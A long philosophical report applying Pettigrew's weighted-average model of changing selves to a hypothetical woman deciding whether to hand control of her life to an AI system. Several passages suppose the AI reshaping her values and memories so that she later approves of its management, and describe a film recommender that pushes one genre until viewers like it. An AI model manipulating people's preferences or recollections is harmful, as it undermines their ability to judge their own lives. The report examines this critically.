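# Weighting present and future selves when AI shapes what the future selves prefer

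## What is the problem of choosing for selves whose values will change?

Decision theory is the study of how a person should choose, given what they believe and value. Its standard form, expected utility theory, suits people whose values stay the same, but most people's values change. Burri's *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022) gives the example of someone who at 20 feels lucky to land a job with constant travel, but at 40 may want to travel for work only occasionally. Some of these changes come with age. Others follow from a choice, such as having a child or moving to another country, and the person choosing can often foresee the change.

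Philosophers have argued since at least the 1980s about whether anyone can choose rationally for a future self whose values will be different. Delegation to AI is a new case of this problem. In this report, "delegation" means giving an AI system lasting control over decisions a person would otherwise make about work, money, company and how to spend the day. Delegation would probably change what the person values, so the AI system would help form the person who later judges how well their life is going.

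### Expected utility

An essay on the Oxford University Press blog explains the standard theory with the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk to a friend's house. The decision depends on how likely rain is and how much the walker would value each possible outcome. The theory represents the strength of a belief as a credence, a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and how much someone values an outcome as a number called a utility.

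Say the walker's credence in rain is 0.3. Carrying an umbrella through rain has utility 4, since the walker stays mostly dry, and carrying it under a clear sky has utility 6. Getting soaked without one has utility 0, and strolling unburdened in the dry has utility 10. The numbers are only for illustration. The walker multiplies each utility by the credence in that outcome and adds up the results:

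- Take the umbrella: 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 6 = 5.4
- Leave it at home: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.0

These sums are the expected utilities of the two options. A rational walker picks the option with the higher expected utility, which here means leaving the umbrella behind. If the credence in rain were above 0.5, a rational walker would take it.

In general, if *a* is an option and *s* runs over the possible states of the world, the value of *a* is

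V(*a*) = Σ P(*s* ‖ *a*) × U(*a* & *s*),

where U is the person's utility function and P(*s* ‖ *a*) is their credence in *s* on the supposition that they choose *a*. The supposition makes no difference to the walker, because carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather. It makes a large difference when the choice affects what the person will be like afterwards.

The utility scale has no natural zero or unit. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) compares it to temperature, which Celsius and Fahrenheit measure equally well. Doubling every utility and adding 1 would not change any of the walker's choices. We can therefore say that one gap in value is twice as large as another, but not that one outcome is four times as good as another. This causes difficulty when two different sets of values are involved, because nothing in the theory so far puts them on a common scale.

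### Whose utilities?

The umbrella calculation needs only one set of utilities, because the walker wants to stay dry now and will still want to in ten minutes.

Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, spent more than a decade trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He valued time with friends and activities outside work more than what parenthood would offer him. But he had seen some of his friends become parents and come to value time with their child more than time with friends. If he adopted, the same might happen to him. His present utilities could then favour staying child-free while the utilities he would have as a parent favoured adopting. Better information would not remove the conflict, since he could know exactly how life as a parent would go and still not know which utilities to base his decision on.

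Always choosing by present values goes wrong in some cases, and so does always choosing by future ones. The Oxford University Press essay describes a year's pass to Disney World that becomes valid only when its holder turns 80. A buyer who considers only their present love of the place will pay a high price for something they are unlikely to enjoy at 80. The essay's writer also considers an unchangeable will that leaves everything to an effective health charity, and expects to move to the political right with age, as many people do. Deferring to that future self would mean following views the writer now abhors.

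Pettigrew holds that credences and utilities are real states of mind from which preferences follow, and that people plainly value different things at different times. He grants that if utilities only summarized a person's preferences among options, the problem would not arise, because the person's present utilities would already cover everything they care about, including how much they care about what they will want later. He separates two kinds of utility. A self is a person at one time, with the values they hold then, and its local utility is how much that self values a whole possible life history. The global utility is the one the person should use to make the choice. The problem is how to get from many local utilities to a single global one.

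### Transformative choices

In *Opting*, an early paper on this problem from the mid-1980s, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that decision theory holds for middle-sized decisions, much as Newton's physics holds for middle-sized objects. It has little to offer on trivial decisions, like which of several identical sweets to take from a bowl, and it breaks down for "big" ones. A big decision, in her sense, is irreversible and likely to transform the person's core beliefs and values. The person knows both facts while deciding, and the rejected option keeps a shadowy presence in their life afterwards. The theory has trouble with these decisions because they change what she called the rationality base, the beliefs and desires by which anyone could assess whether an act was rational. The person has one base before the decision and another after it, and can deliberate only from the first.

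L. A. Paul revived the subject in *Transformative Experience* (2014), with parenthood as the main example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's "Transformative Experience" describes her account of such experiences. They are epistemically transformative because they teach a person what something is like, which the person could learn only by undergoing it. They are also personally transformative because they change the person's core preferences, goals and ways of navigating the world. A choice is transformative if at least one option is likely to lead to such an experience.

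An epistemic transformation leaves the chooser not knowing what value to assign to an outcome, and philosophers disagree about how far testimony or imagination can fill that gap. A personal transformation changes the chooser's values, so the same outcome can have one value by their present preferences and another by their later ones. This second problem is the one at issue here, and it remains even for someone who can foresee their whole later life.

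### Three answers that Pettigrew rejects

Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a collective of past, present and future selves and choosing by a weighted average of their utilities. He rejects three other proposals before reaching this one.

One answer is to satisfy at each time whatever the person values at that time. Someone who likes lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays should order chocolate on Monday for delivery on Friday. On this answer, the person's values don't change, because they always value the pleasure of eating and only the source of that pleasure varies. Pettigrew accepts this for ice cream. But to cover careers and children, the unchanging value has to be something as general as "getting what I endorse at the time", and he thinks the answer then has two problems.

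Pettigrew gives two counterexamples to the view that we should satisfy, at each moment, the values we hold at that moment. Chinara longs to have written a novel, but she knows that she will care little for the daily work of writing it and that the longing will vanish once the book is done. If she writes it, she will never get what she wants at the time she wants it, yet writing it seems perfectly rational. Aneri is choosing between conservation work, which suits her present values fairly well, and the police. Police work would make her value conformity more, and would then suit her new values very slightly better than conservation suits her present ones. The view requires her to join the police, and would do so however drastically the work changed her. Pettigrew objects that this ignores her current values altogether, and asks what valuing something could amount to if a person would give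 up the value for a slightly better fit. A reader who thinks that only satisfaction matters could accept the result about Aneri, but would find Chinara's case harder to dismiss.

**One answer is to let higher-order utilities decide.** People have preferences about their preferences. Someone may enjoy reality television but wish they enjoyed Handel. In one version of the adoption case, the chooser prefers to remain child-free but would rather be a person who preferred parenthood, so on this answer they should adopt. Pettigrew's first objection is that higher-order utilities often change along with the ordinary ones. *Big Decisions* (Ullmann-Margalit 2006) describes a man who put off having children because he did not want to become boring, like all his friends who had them. He eventually had a child, became boring just as he had feared, and was happy. He had not wanted to be that sort of person,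 but afterwards he seems to have approved of being one. Appealing to his second-order preferences therefore raises the same question of whether to use the earlier or later ones, and appealing to third-order preferences starts a regress.

The other complaint is that higher-order utilities have no special authority. If a person's wants conflict with their wants about those wants, they can resolve the conflict by revising either. Pettigrew finds no principled reason to always favor the higher-order wants.

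One possible solution is to look for the one true set of utilities. Perhaps some things really are more valuable than others, and a person's utilities are their best estimates of those values. An apparent change of values would then be a change of opinion about the facts. In Pettigrew's example, Effie, aged 20, is deciding whether to enlist in the army. She has a credence of 0.5 that an army career has an objective utility of 9 and the same credence that it has a utility of 1, so she values it at 5. By 30 she will lean heavily one way or the other. If her credences are then 0.9 and 0.1, she will value the career at 8.2, and if they are reversed, at 1.8. She now thinks these two futures equally likely, and their average is 5. Her present estimate already takes account of what her later selves may think, so there is no conflict between her selves to resolve.

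Changes of belief rarely cause the trouble that changes of value do. Pettigrew's explanation is that all of a person's selves aim at the truth in their beliefs, so the present self can treat the other selves' opinions as evidence and then act on its own opinion, and none of them can complain of unfair treatment. But if there is no truth for values to aim at, a self whose values the present self overrides can complain.

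Pettigrew doesn't deny that there are some objective facts about value. Almost everyone agrees that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger. But this answer also requires facts about whether self-direction is better than conformity, whether physics is better than playing in a band, and how much better in each case. He finds it extremely implausible that such facts exist. That doesn't refute the answer, and a reader with firmer views about objective value can disagree with him. Even such a reader has to decide which later opinions to trust. Someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes they will feel sure they are floating in outer space, but that gives them no reason to believe it now.

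### Mara

Mara, an invented character, must choose between keeping control over her life and permanently delegating it to an AI system. Keeping control is worth 6 to her at every time. A life run by the AI is worth 2 by her present values and *k* by the values she would later have. Each number is a local utility, the value that one of her selves places on the whole life, and for now all of them are on a common scale.

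| | By her present values | By her later values |
|---|---|---|
| Keep control | 6 | 6 |
| Delegate | 2 | *k* |

If *k* is below 6, every self prefers that she keep control, so there is no puzzle. If *k* is 10, her present self prefers keeping control by a margin of 4, and her later self prefers having delegated by the same margin. Writing *k* as a single number also leaves out the epistemic side of transformation, since the real Mara could only guess at *k*.

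Mara's case so far resembles adopting a child, but it differs in where *k* comes from. A child changes its parents' values without taking over their decisions. Emigrants also still run their own lives, though their values tend to shift towards those of the new society, according to research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi that Pettigrew mentions in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021). Mara's AI would both carry out her choices and influence the values by which she judges them. It could raise *k* by running her life well or by bringing her round to whatever it was already doing. Villiger's *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (2026), following the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, describes a small version of the second route, in which a film recommender that could become more accurate by learning what viewers like instead shows them the same type of film until they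 like it.

The contrast is imperfect, because a police force also has an interest in recruits who value conformity and trains them accordingly. But its hold on Aneri covers only her working life, and she can resign, while Mara would be giving up most of the decisions through which she might later change course. The AI may also have its own aims, which need not match Mara's before or after her values change. If so, a high *k* might reflect those aims more than anything good about her life.

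Ullmann-Margalit's practical advice for big decisions helps less than usual here. She suggested breaking them into small, reversible steps, such as living together before marrying, or teaching for a term in a foreign country before taking a permanent chair there. But during a trial month, the AI would already be influencing the person who has to assess the trial. She also described people who drift, making a series of minor decisions and seeing only in retrospect that together these determined the course of their lives. Someone could easily come to delegate to an AI in this way, one convenience after another, without ever consciously making the choice Mara faces.

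Mara could not settle the matter by asking the AI either. Villiger considers an idealised system that draws correct conclusions from whatever data exist, and supposes for the sake of argument that it could foresee both the value of a transformative outcome and the shift in the person's values. He argues that the rational choice would still be open, because how much present preferences should count against future ones is a normative question that prediction cannot answer. Villiger's AI only advises a person who still decides, whereas Mara's would go on to run her life. Even an exact forecast of *k* would therefore be partly a forecast of the AI's own conduct.

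## How does Pettigrew's model add up the utilities of different selves?

In Pettigrew's model, Mara's present self chooses on behalf of the collective of all her selves. The July 2018 draft of the book compares this collective to the University of Bristol, which is a single institution that existed in both 1925 and 2018 but also consists of all its past, present and future members. The present self acts as the collective's chief executive until the next self takes over.

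Choosing then means combining opinions, as when climate scientists pool their estimates of sea-level rise. One difference is that Mara's choice affects who belongs to the group, because AI-shaped selves will exist if she delegates and other selves will exist if she keeps control.

Pettigrew considers having the group combine its members' rankings of the options, but the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of doing so can meet three conditions he thought reasonable. Pettigrew's deeper objection is that rankings leave out how strongly a member prefers one option to another. Someone who loves police work and barely cares for any other career may rank five careers in the same order as someone who likes all five almost equally.

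The group could instead combine its members' expected utilities, which do reflect strength of feeling. Pettigrew worries that people can agree on a conclusion for incompatible reasons. Suppose ten miners are trapped in one of two flooding shafts, A or B. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one kills all ten, and blocking neither kills one. Kai is certain they are in A and Leo is certain they are in B, so each thinks that blocking one of the shafts is better than blocking neither. But if they give their beliefs equal weight, blocking either shaft saves five miners on average and blocking neither saves nine. Pettigrew concludes that a group should first combine the credences and utilities behind its members' preferences, and only then work out what to do.

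### The formula

Start with a single state, which covers both outward events and the utilities the person will have at each time. Each self in that state places a value on the whole history. Multiplying each of these local utilities by that self's weight and adding up the results gives the global utility:

G(*a* & *s*) = Σᵢ αᵢ(*s*) × Uᵢ(*a* & *s*)

Uᵢ(*a* & *s*) is the utility that the self at time *i* in state *s* gives to the history in which the person chooses *a* and events go as they do in *s*. αᵢ(*s*) is that self's weight, and the weights in each state sum to 1. Since the person usually doesn't know which state will come about, the last step is the same as in the umbrella example:

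V(*a*) = Σₛ P(*s* ‖ *a*) × G(*a* & *s*)

Suppose Mara ignores her past selves and gives her present and later selves half the weight each. Her present self values a life run by the AI at 2. She has a credence of 0.7 that she would come to value it at 10, and 0.3 that she would come to hate it and value it at 1. The global utility is 6 in the first state and 1.5 in the second, so letting the AI run her life is worth 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 4.65. Keeping control is worth 6, so she should keep it.

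All the credences in this calculation belong to the present self, who has already treated the other selves' opinions as evidence. This gives Mara some protection. If the AI persuaded her later self that it is an excellent manager, that belief would carry no weight of its own in her decision today. But if the AI changed her later utilities, the change would count directly.

The formula also counts each self's opinion only of the history in which that self exists. If Mara delegates, her AI-shaped self may look back on independence with horror or longing, but neither affects the result. *Prudence for changing selves* (Bykvist 2006) had already defended a similar principle, using the example of someone who will wish they were single if they marry and wish they were married if they stay single. Bykvist argues that how this person would have felt about the life they never led is irrelevant to what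 they prudentially ought to do.

Pettigrew supports the principle with an example about taste. One pill makes a diner love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more. A second pill makes the diner hate both, though the ice cream slightly less. A cafeteria offers the first pill followed by sorbet, or the second followed by ice cream. Either pill leaves the diner preferring the ice cream to the sorbet. Even so, the first menu is obviously better, because the diner eats a dessert they love instead of one they hate.

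The example is convincing about desserts, but a reader who thinks regret is bad in itself may want regret to count for more when the choice is about a whole life. The formula can include regret only through the local utilities, if a self values its own history less because it regrets a choice.

### Aneri's choice and Mara's

Aneri, who is choosing between the police and conservation work, shows how much depends on the weights. Pettigrew gives her these utilities for the purpose of illustration:

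| | Past self | Present self | Later self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Conservation officer | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Conservation work is worth 6 however she divides the weights, since all her selves in that history value it at 6. If her later self in the police history has weight *w*, police work is worth 2(1 − *w*) + 18*w*, or 2 + 16*w*, which is more than 6 if *w* is more than 1/4.

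More generally, let *m* be the value of the transforming option by her present and past values, *n* the value of the other option, and *k* the value of the transforming option by her later values. If *m* < *n* < *k*, she should choose to be transformed when

*w* > (*n* − *m*) / (*k* − *m*).

Pettigrew infers that Aneri should take a job she now dislikes only if the rise in utility is substantial and the discount on her later self is small. He adds that most people choose a career early, so a realistic version would have many later selves whose weights add up.

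Setting *k* at 18 overstates the case for the police job, since the job was supposed to suit her later values only very slightly better than conservation suits her present ones. If *k* were 6.5, the threshold would be 4/4.5, or about 0.89, so the police job would come out ahead only if her later self got nearly all the weight.

Mara's case has the same form, with *m* = 2 and *n* = 6. If *k* is 10, she should delegate when her AI-shaped selves have more than half the weight. The threshold falls to 1/4 if *k* is 18 and to 1/10 if *k* is 42. For any fixed positive weight on those selves, a high enough *k* means she should delegate, which is worrying when the AI can influence *k*.

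### Why a weighted average?

A group could combine its members' utilities in other ways, such as taking the median or multiplying them together. Pettigrew bases his argument for weighted averages on what he calls the principle of minimal mutilation. When members disagree, the combined utilities must differ from those of at least some members, but they should not differ more than necessary.

He illustrates this with three friends deciding between the cinema and darts. Omar's utilities for the two are 3 and 6, Pepijn's are 8 and 9, and Quentin's are 6 and 3. Suppose someone proposes 6 and 1 as the group's utilities. Plotted as points on a graph, the friends' utilities form a triangle, and the proposal lies outside it. Moving the proposal to 6 and 4 brings it closer to all three friends. Every weighted average lies inside the triangle or on its edge, and no move from there brings it closer to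 everyone. The same holds for any number of people and outcomes, by a theorem that goes back to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti.

The theorem relies on measuring distance in the ordinary straight-line way. Pettigrew defends this with five conditions on any measure of the distance between two people's utilities. Some are mild, such as the condition that two people who give a new outcome the same utility should be no further apart than before. The most demanding condition applies when two people agree on which of two outcomes is better. If one of them then swaps the utilities of those outcomes, the two people must end up further apart, and any two swaps across the same gaps in utility must separate them equally.

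Someone who measured distance by adding up the differences could reject the condition on swaps, and the conclusion along with it. Suppose one self values two outcomes at 0 and 0, and another values them at 1 and 1. By this measure, the pair 1 and 0 is a distance of 1 from each self, and no other pair is closer to both, yet it is not an average of the two selves' values. Pettigrew says that every known way of combining attitudes lacks some feature that people have found attractive. His argument makes averaging a reasonable choice, but I don't think it is the only rational one.

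Even if the argument succeeds completely, it barely limits Mara's global utility for a delegated life. Her two selves value that life at 2 and 10, and every number from 2 to 10 is a weighted average of those values. The argument therefore rules out a global utility of 11 but allows both 3 and 9.

### Describing outcomes in more or less detail

The philosopher Matthias Hild showed that averaging can give different answers depending on how finely someone describes the outcomes. Pettigrew illustrates this with an example in which two friends, Maura and Noni, can either stay at home, which is worth 0 to both, or see a film called *Washington*. The film is either a biopic of the president or a political drama. Maura values the biopic at 3 and the drama at −5, and is 75% confident that it is the biopic. Noni's utilities and credences are the other way round.

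Each of them expects to get 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 from going. If the outcome is simply "see *Washington*", the average is 1 and they should go. But if they average their utilities for each kind of film separately, the average is −1 for both the biopic and the drama, so they should stay at home whichever film is showing.

This can also happen within one life. Suppose the AI will give Mara either a quiet life or a busy one and train her tastes to match, so that her later self values the life she gets at 12 and the other at 0. By then she has forgotten how the AI works and thinks the two equally likely, so she values "a life run by the AI" at 6. With equal weights, delegating is worth (2 + 6)/2 = 4 on the coarse description, and Mara should keep control. On the finer description it is worth (2 + 12)/2 = 7, and she should delegate. The coarse figure is lower because it includes her later self's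 mistaken credences, which the formula is supposed to leave out.

The 2018 draft has its own single-person example, about adopting a child called Sophie, but the arithmetic is wrong. It assigns a probability of 1/6 to a state in which Sophie is an introvert and her parent has learned for certain that she is an extrovert, when the credences in the example make that probability 0. With the right probabilities, adopting is worth 2 on both descriptions and the reversal disappears. A reversal within one life needs a further condition, such as a later self who no longer knows what an earlier one knew, or weights that vary from state to state.

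Pettigrew replies to Hild by picking out one level of description as the right one. The person should describe outcomes finely enough that no further detail would change the utilities of any past, present or possible future self. Someone who cares only about pleasure and pain must specify those, but can leave out the number of stars and Mozart's height.

The reply works in principle, and in Mara's case it implies that she should use 7. But it is demanding, because she has to include everything that any of her possible selves might care about. With an AI shaping those selves, she may have little idea what those things are.

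### Lives with different numbers of selves

Pettigrew also assumes that every state contains the same number of selves. In the draft's last chapter he lists this as one of three simplifications, then discusses only the other two, which concern attitudes to risk and imprecise beliefs and values.

The assumption matters if delegation could lengthen Mara's life. Suppose there is one self per decade, and she has four decades left after the present one if the AI doesn't extend her life and six if it does. Suppose also that every later self values the delegated life at 6.8 and that all the selves get equal weight. With four later selves, delegating is worth (2 + 4 × 6.8)/5 = 5.84, which is less than the 6 she gets from keeping control. With six, it is worth (2 + 6 × 6.8)/7 = 6.11. Each self's utility is the same in both cases, but the present self, who values delegating at only 2, has one-seventh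 of the weight in the second case instead of one-fifth.

Adding the utilities instead of averaging them would make things worse. The scale has no natural zero, so someone could add 10 to every utility and favour whichever life contained more selves. A better fix is to give the present self the same weight in every history and divide the rest among the later selves, however many there are. Pettigrew's formula allows this, since the weights can differ from state to state. This weighting would also keep the answer the same whether Mara counted one self per decade or one per year.

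### Putting two selves on one scale

These calculations assume that a 10 from Mara's later self and a 6 from her present self are on the same scale. That is hard to secure because of how utilities are measured. Pettigrew uses a standard method based on gambles, which sets the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 100. If someone is indifferent between getting an outcome for sure and taking a gamble with an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst, the sure outcome has a utility of 80. The idea is that people take bigger risks for things they want more. The economist John Harsanyi gave the example of a person who risks their life escaping a despotic government to get a university education.

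This method gives each self its own scale, so one self's 80 can't be compared with another's. Suppose Mara gives her two selves equal weight and *k* is 12. Delegating is then worth 7 and beats keeping control. If she measured her later self's utilities in units twice as large, *k* would be 6, delegating would be worth 4, and she should keep control, even though her later self's preferences would be the same. Doubling a self's numbers has much the same effect as doubling its weight, so "equal weight" means nothing until the selves share a scale.

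Harsanyi proposed that one person could imagine being each individual in each situation and rank all the combinations. Mara would ask whether she would rather be her present self in one life or her AI-shaped self in another. Pettigrew doubts that people can do this reliably in the cases that matter most. For example, someone who has never been a parent may be unable to judge whether losing their own job now would be worse than being a parent whose child has lost a job.

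**The zero-one rule** sets every self's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. Pettigrew objects to it with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining more horrible tortures. Each one becomes his new worst outcome and raises the utility of every outcome between it and his best, including lemon ice cream. For example, an outcome halfway between his best and worst has a utility of 0.5. If he then imagines something bad enough to double the range, that outcome's utility rises to 0.75. Yet his life has not improved, and it is hard to believe that he values ice cream more.

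The fixed-points proposal adapts the philosopher Jacob Ross's idea for comparing moral theories. It uses two outcomes, one better than the other, whose values have not changed, to align the selves' utility scales. Pettigrew shows that Aneri's love of chocolate ice cream and her milder liking for vanilla don't work as fixed points, though both would presumably survive police training. A complete description of any outcome includes how much conformity it involves, and she values conformity differently after the training. A vague description like "eating chocolate ice cream" doesn't help either, because its utility depends on the life in which she expects to eat it. If she thinks the two careers equally likely and chocolate adds 1 to the utility of either, eating chocolate is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 7 = 5 to her. Once she knows she is in the police, it is worth 19.

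The difference that chocolate makes compared with vanilla in an otherwise identical life may stay the same. The fixed-interval proposal uses that difference as a common unit. A common unit would be enough for a group whose members were the same whatever it chose, because moving one member's zero point would change every option's score by the same amount. But Mara's AI-shaped self exists only if she delegates. If *k* is 12 and someone lowers that self's zero point by 4 relative to the others, *k* becomes 8. Delegating then falls from 7 to 5 while keeping control stays at 6, so the ranking reverses again.

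Pettigrew's own proposal, **matching intervals**, does not need any value to stay the same. It asks the person to compare a change over time with a gap between two outcomes at one time. Let U₀ be an earlier self's utilities and U₁ a later self's. The person finds two outcomes, *o*₁ and *o*₂, for which they judge that

U₀(*o*₁) − U₀(*o*₂) = U₀(*o*₂) − U₁(*o*₂).

Two suitable judgements of this kind fix both the unit and the zero.

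The method could work for Mara as follows, using slightly different gaps. By her old values, a life run by the AI is worth 2, the same life without her friends is worth 0, keeping control is worth 6, and the best life she can imagine is worth 10. After delegating, her preferences between gambles give the AI-run life a score of 80 and the friendless version 40, on a scale from 0 to 100. She judges that the AI-run life has risen in value for her by the old gap between it and the best life, which was 8, so it is now worth 10. She also judges that the friendless version has risen by the old gap between it and keeping control, which takes it from 0 to 6. These two judgments fix the conversion from her new scores to the old scale, which is to divide by 10 and add 2.

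Pettigrew thinks people can reasonably be expected to make such comparisons, since they never have to say how intense a desire is in absolute terms. This proposal is the best of those he considers. But Mara needs the answers before she delegates, so her present self has to predict comparisons that only her later self can make.

### When the AI changes the reference points

Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes the general difficulty of finding a stable standard of well-being when the preferences that set it are unstable. Delegating to the AI makes this worse, because the AI could affect the values Mara uses to compare her selves.

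Suppose she uses the gap between chocolate and vanilla as her unit of utility, and the AI, which now orders her food, halves her preference for chocolate. If she still treats the gap as unchanged, all her later utilities will double. With the zero fixed, a *k* of 10 becomes 20, and the weight needed to justify delegating falls from 1/2 to about 0.22. She would appear to value her new life twice as much only because her preference for chocolate had weakened, and this could happen without the AI intending it.

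Matching intervals avoid this error but rely on memory. Mara has to recall how far apart she once placed two outcomes, and an AI that kept her diary and chose which old photographs to show her could influence what she recalls. Suppose she matches the rise in the AI-run life to a remembered gap of 10 when the right gap was 8. Then *k* is 12 instead of 10. If her later self has a weight of 0.45, this small memory error raises the total for delegating from 5.6 to 6.5, which reverses the decision.

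Mara could write down her comparisons before delegating and leave them with a friend. She would then have a record of the old gaps, but she would still have to rely on her later self's sense of how much had changed.

### What the reviewers press

In a 2021 review in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, David Strohmaier suggests that higher-order utilities deserve more than the three pages Pettigrew gives them, especially as they return later in the book. They matter in Mara's case because she may care less about how the AI would run her life than about becoming someone who lets it. The formula can include that concern in her present self's utility of 2, but the concern then gets only the weight assigned to that self, however deeply she holds it.

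Burri's broader criticism is that the model gives limited practical guidance. In an example from the finished book, Fernando can bind himself to giving 10% of his pension payments to effective charities. He wants to do this now, but knows that after retiring he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. The rational part of the theory requires only that his weights sum to 1, so it can support either choice.

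Pettigrew suggests several reasonable ways of setting weights, one of which is to favour selves whose values are closer to the present self's. That weighting supports Fernando's giving to charity. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and knows that she will later prefer charity. Under the same weighting, she should bind herself to the portraits. Burri thinks she could reasonably give her retired self more weight because its values are morally better, and points out that the model allows this too.

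That flexibility limits the model's use as a guide. Burri thinks people can use it to check decisions they have reached in other ways, and still recommends the book, doubting that any work in decision theory could do much better. I think the formula is a little more useful than that to Mara, because she can use it to work out exactly what she has to decide. If *k* is 10, she should delegate only if her AI-shaped selves deserve more than half the weight, and she needs some further reason to think they do.

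## How much weight should each self get in ordinary cases?

We first need to know how much weight Mara's later selves would get if nothing unusual had shaped them. Then we can ask whether the AI's part in forming them matters. For now, we will assume that her values would drift after delegating much as people's values drift after they move to another city.

Pettigrew thinks rationality demands little of a person beyond taking a weighted average of their selves' preferences. He examines further rules and finds that nearly all fail as requirements of rationality, while the few that survive look more like moral duties. Decision theorists usually stop at what rationality demands, but Pettigrew also offers considerations that a person might find useful in setting weights, though ignoring them wouldn't be irrational.

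### Duties to other selves

The present self's most basic duty to a person's other selves comes from its power to act. Pettigrew imagines a group of kidnapped people whose captor lets only one of them make decisions at a time, with the role passing from person to person. Whoever has the role ought to take the others' preferences into account, even if they owe the others no favours. A person's selves are in a similar position, since only the present one can act.

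Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes this as a duty to give every other self at least some weight, unless something cancels it, as morally abhorrent values do. Someone who now finds eating meat morally abhorrent need not give any weight to a past self who valued it. But the present self decides what counts as abhorrent, so a person who had just adopted a harsh creed could use the exception to ignore all their more tolerant selves. If Mara merely finds a managed life dull, her later self keeps some weight, but that weight could fall to zero if Mara thinks it is wrong for anyone to hand over responsibility for their own life.

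The same paper says a person may have a duty to give significant weight to selves whom a decision affects disproportionately. This favours later Mara, who would live under the AI for decades. But the paper doesn't specify how much weight is significant, and Mara's decision would be different at a weight of 0.4 than at 0.6.

### Past selves and their sacrifices

The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to decide partly on the basis of what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew tests this view with the case of Bill, a lifelong atheist who is proud of facing death without religion. On his deathbed, Bill is terrified and wants a priest. If past values count for nothing, he should call one, which many people find hard to accept. Brandt replied that Bill's new desire is not "ideal" and that he can ignore it. But Brandt also held that Bill should ignore his past values, so Bill would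 have no basis for deciding.

But Pettigrew doesn't think Bill's case shows that past values matter. In his view, Bill is still an atheist at heart, and fear is tempting him to act against values he still holds. He contrasts Bill with Brenda, an atheist who converts after spending days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is then fatally injured on the way home. Her values really have changed, and it seems fine for her to call a priest.

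Pettigrew's own argument for giving weight to past selves uses the example of Blandine, who for years wanted to play in a band and explore emotion through music. Two weeks ago her values changed abruptly, and now she wants to study particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join their band and a university offers her a place. Her earlier selves gave up time with friends to practise and study, and without their work she would not have the offer. Pettigrew compares her to Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up painting and country walks to teach her and hoped she would go to university. It seems reasonable for Roshni to let that hope tip a close decision. He concludes that a self who justly benefits from the sacrifices of earlier selves ought to give their preferences some weight, and more weight when the sacrifices were bigger.

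Pettigrew counts an act as a sacrifice only if the person expects no compensation and would receive none even if their intentions were fulfilled. This keeps the principle from rewarding people who do favours in order to be owed something. But it also means that Blandine's earlier selves, as he first describes them, made no sacrifice. They studied so that she could support herself while making music. If she had become a musician, they would have got what they were working for, so their efforts were an investment. He recovers the duty by supposing instead that they worked to leave her a free choice. People probably don't often work for their own futures with that aim, so the duty may apply less widely than the example suggests.

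Where it does apply, it counts against delegating. Suppose Mara spent her twenties and thirties building an independent life, and her selves from those years also value a life run by the AI at 2. If she gives them 0.2 of the weight and splits the rest evenly between her present and later selves, later Mara gets 0.4. Delegating is then worth 5.2, and she should keep control.

### Selves who share few memories and beliefs

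Most people prefer good things sooner. The risk of dying before the later ones arrive explains little of this preference. Suppose someone would rather have one block of chocolate today than two in a week, and values every block equally. If the risk of death were the whole explanation, they would have to think they had at least a 50% chance of dying within the week.

The philosopher Derek Parfit had a different explanation. A person shares more memories, beliefs and hopes with their self of next month than with their self of thirty years from now. They can care less about the distant self for the same sort of reason that they care less about a stranger than about a close friend. Distance in time doesn't matter in itself, but connectedness usually fades with it. In *Personal Identity and Rationality*, Parfit (1982) held that being the same person over time consists in certain other facts and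 is not a further fact. If that is right, he argued, the traditional conception of prudence is indefensible.

Pettigrew holds that the present self may give less weight to selves with whom it shares little, although it doesn't have to. He says the same about selves whose values are far from its own, but this raises separate problems when the choice produces those values.

*Nudging for changing selves* gives the example of someone who values a child-free life at 12, now and later. They value life as a parent at 8 now, but would value it at 128 after adopting. Their present self barely recognises itself in the future parent and gives that parent only a quarter of the weight. Adopting is still worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, which is more than 12, so they should adopt. Any weight above 1/30 would lead to the same choice. With the same weights, Mara should keep control if *k* is 10, because delegating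 is then worth only 4. Delegating is better only if *k* is above 18.

Discounting also makes selves disagree even when their tastes never change. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) models one person as a series of selves with preferences over consumption at different times. For all of them to agree, the person would have to value past consumption more than present consumption, and more the further back it was, which few people do. For example, if Monday's self values Tuesday's chocolate half as much as Monday's, then Tuesday's self agrees only if it values Monday's chocolate twice as much as Tuesday's.

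### The money pump

Ahmed (2018) argues in *Rationality and Future Discounting* that discounting by psychological connection is irrational because it leaves people open to exploitation. The problem arises because of how memories fade, which makes connectedness drop steeply at first and then level off. A person forgets most of the small details of the present moment within an hour, but the self a year and an hour from now has almost as much in common with the present self as the self a year and a minute from now does.

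Suppose a block of chocolate tomorrow counts for 0.7 of a block today. A block in 30 days counts for 0.40, and one in 31 days for 0.39. A trader offers 10 blocks on day 30 or 12 blocks on day 31:

- Seen from today, the 10 blocks are worth 10 × 0.40 = 4.0 and the 12 blocks are worth 12 × 0.39 = 4.68.
- Seen from day 30, the 10 blocks are worth 10 and the 12 blocks are worth 12 × 0.7 = 8.4.

Today the person would pay a small fee to get the 12 blocks instead of the 10. On day 30 they would pay another fee to switch back. They would then have paid two fees for the 10 blocks they could have had for free.

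The economist Robert Strotz studied this problem in the 1950s. A person who applies the same discounting rule every day can avoid the trap only if that rule is exponential. A good *d* days away then counts for β^*d*, where β is a fixed number, so each extra day of delay takes off the same proportion. The discounting in the example isn't exponential, because one extra day takes off 30% when the chocolate is near and only 2.5% when it is a month away.

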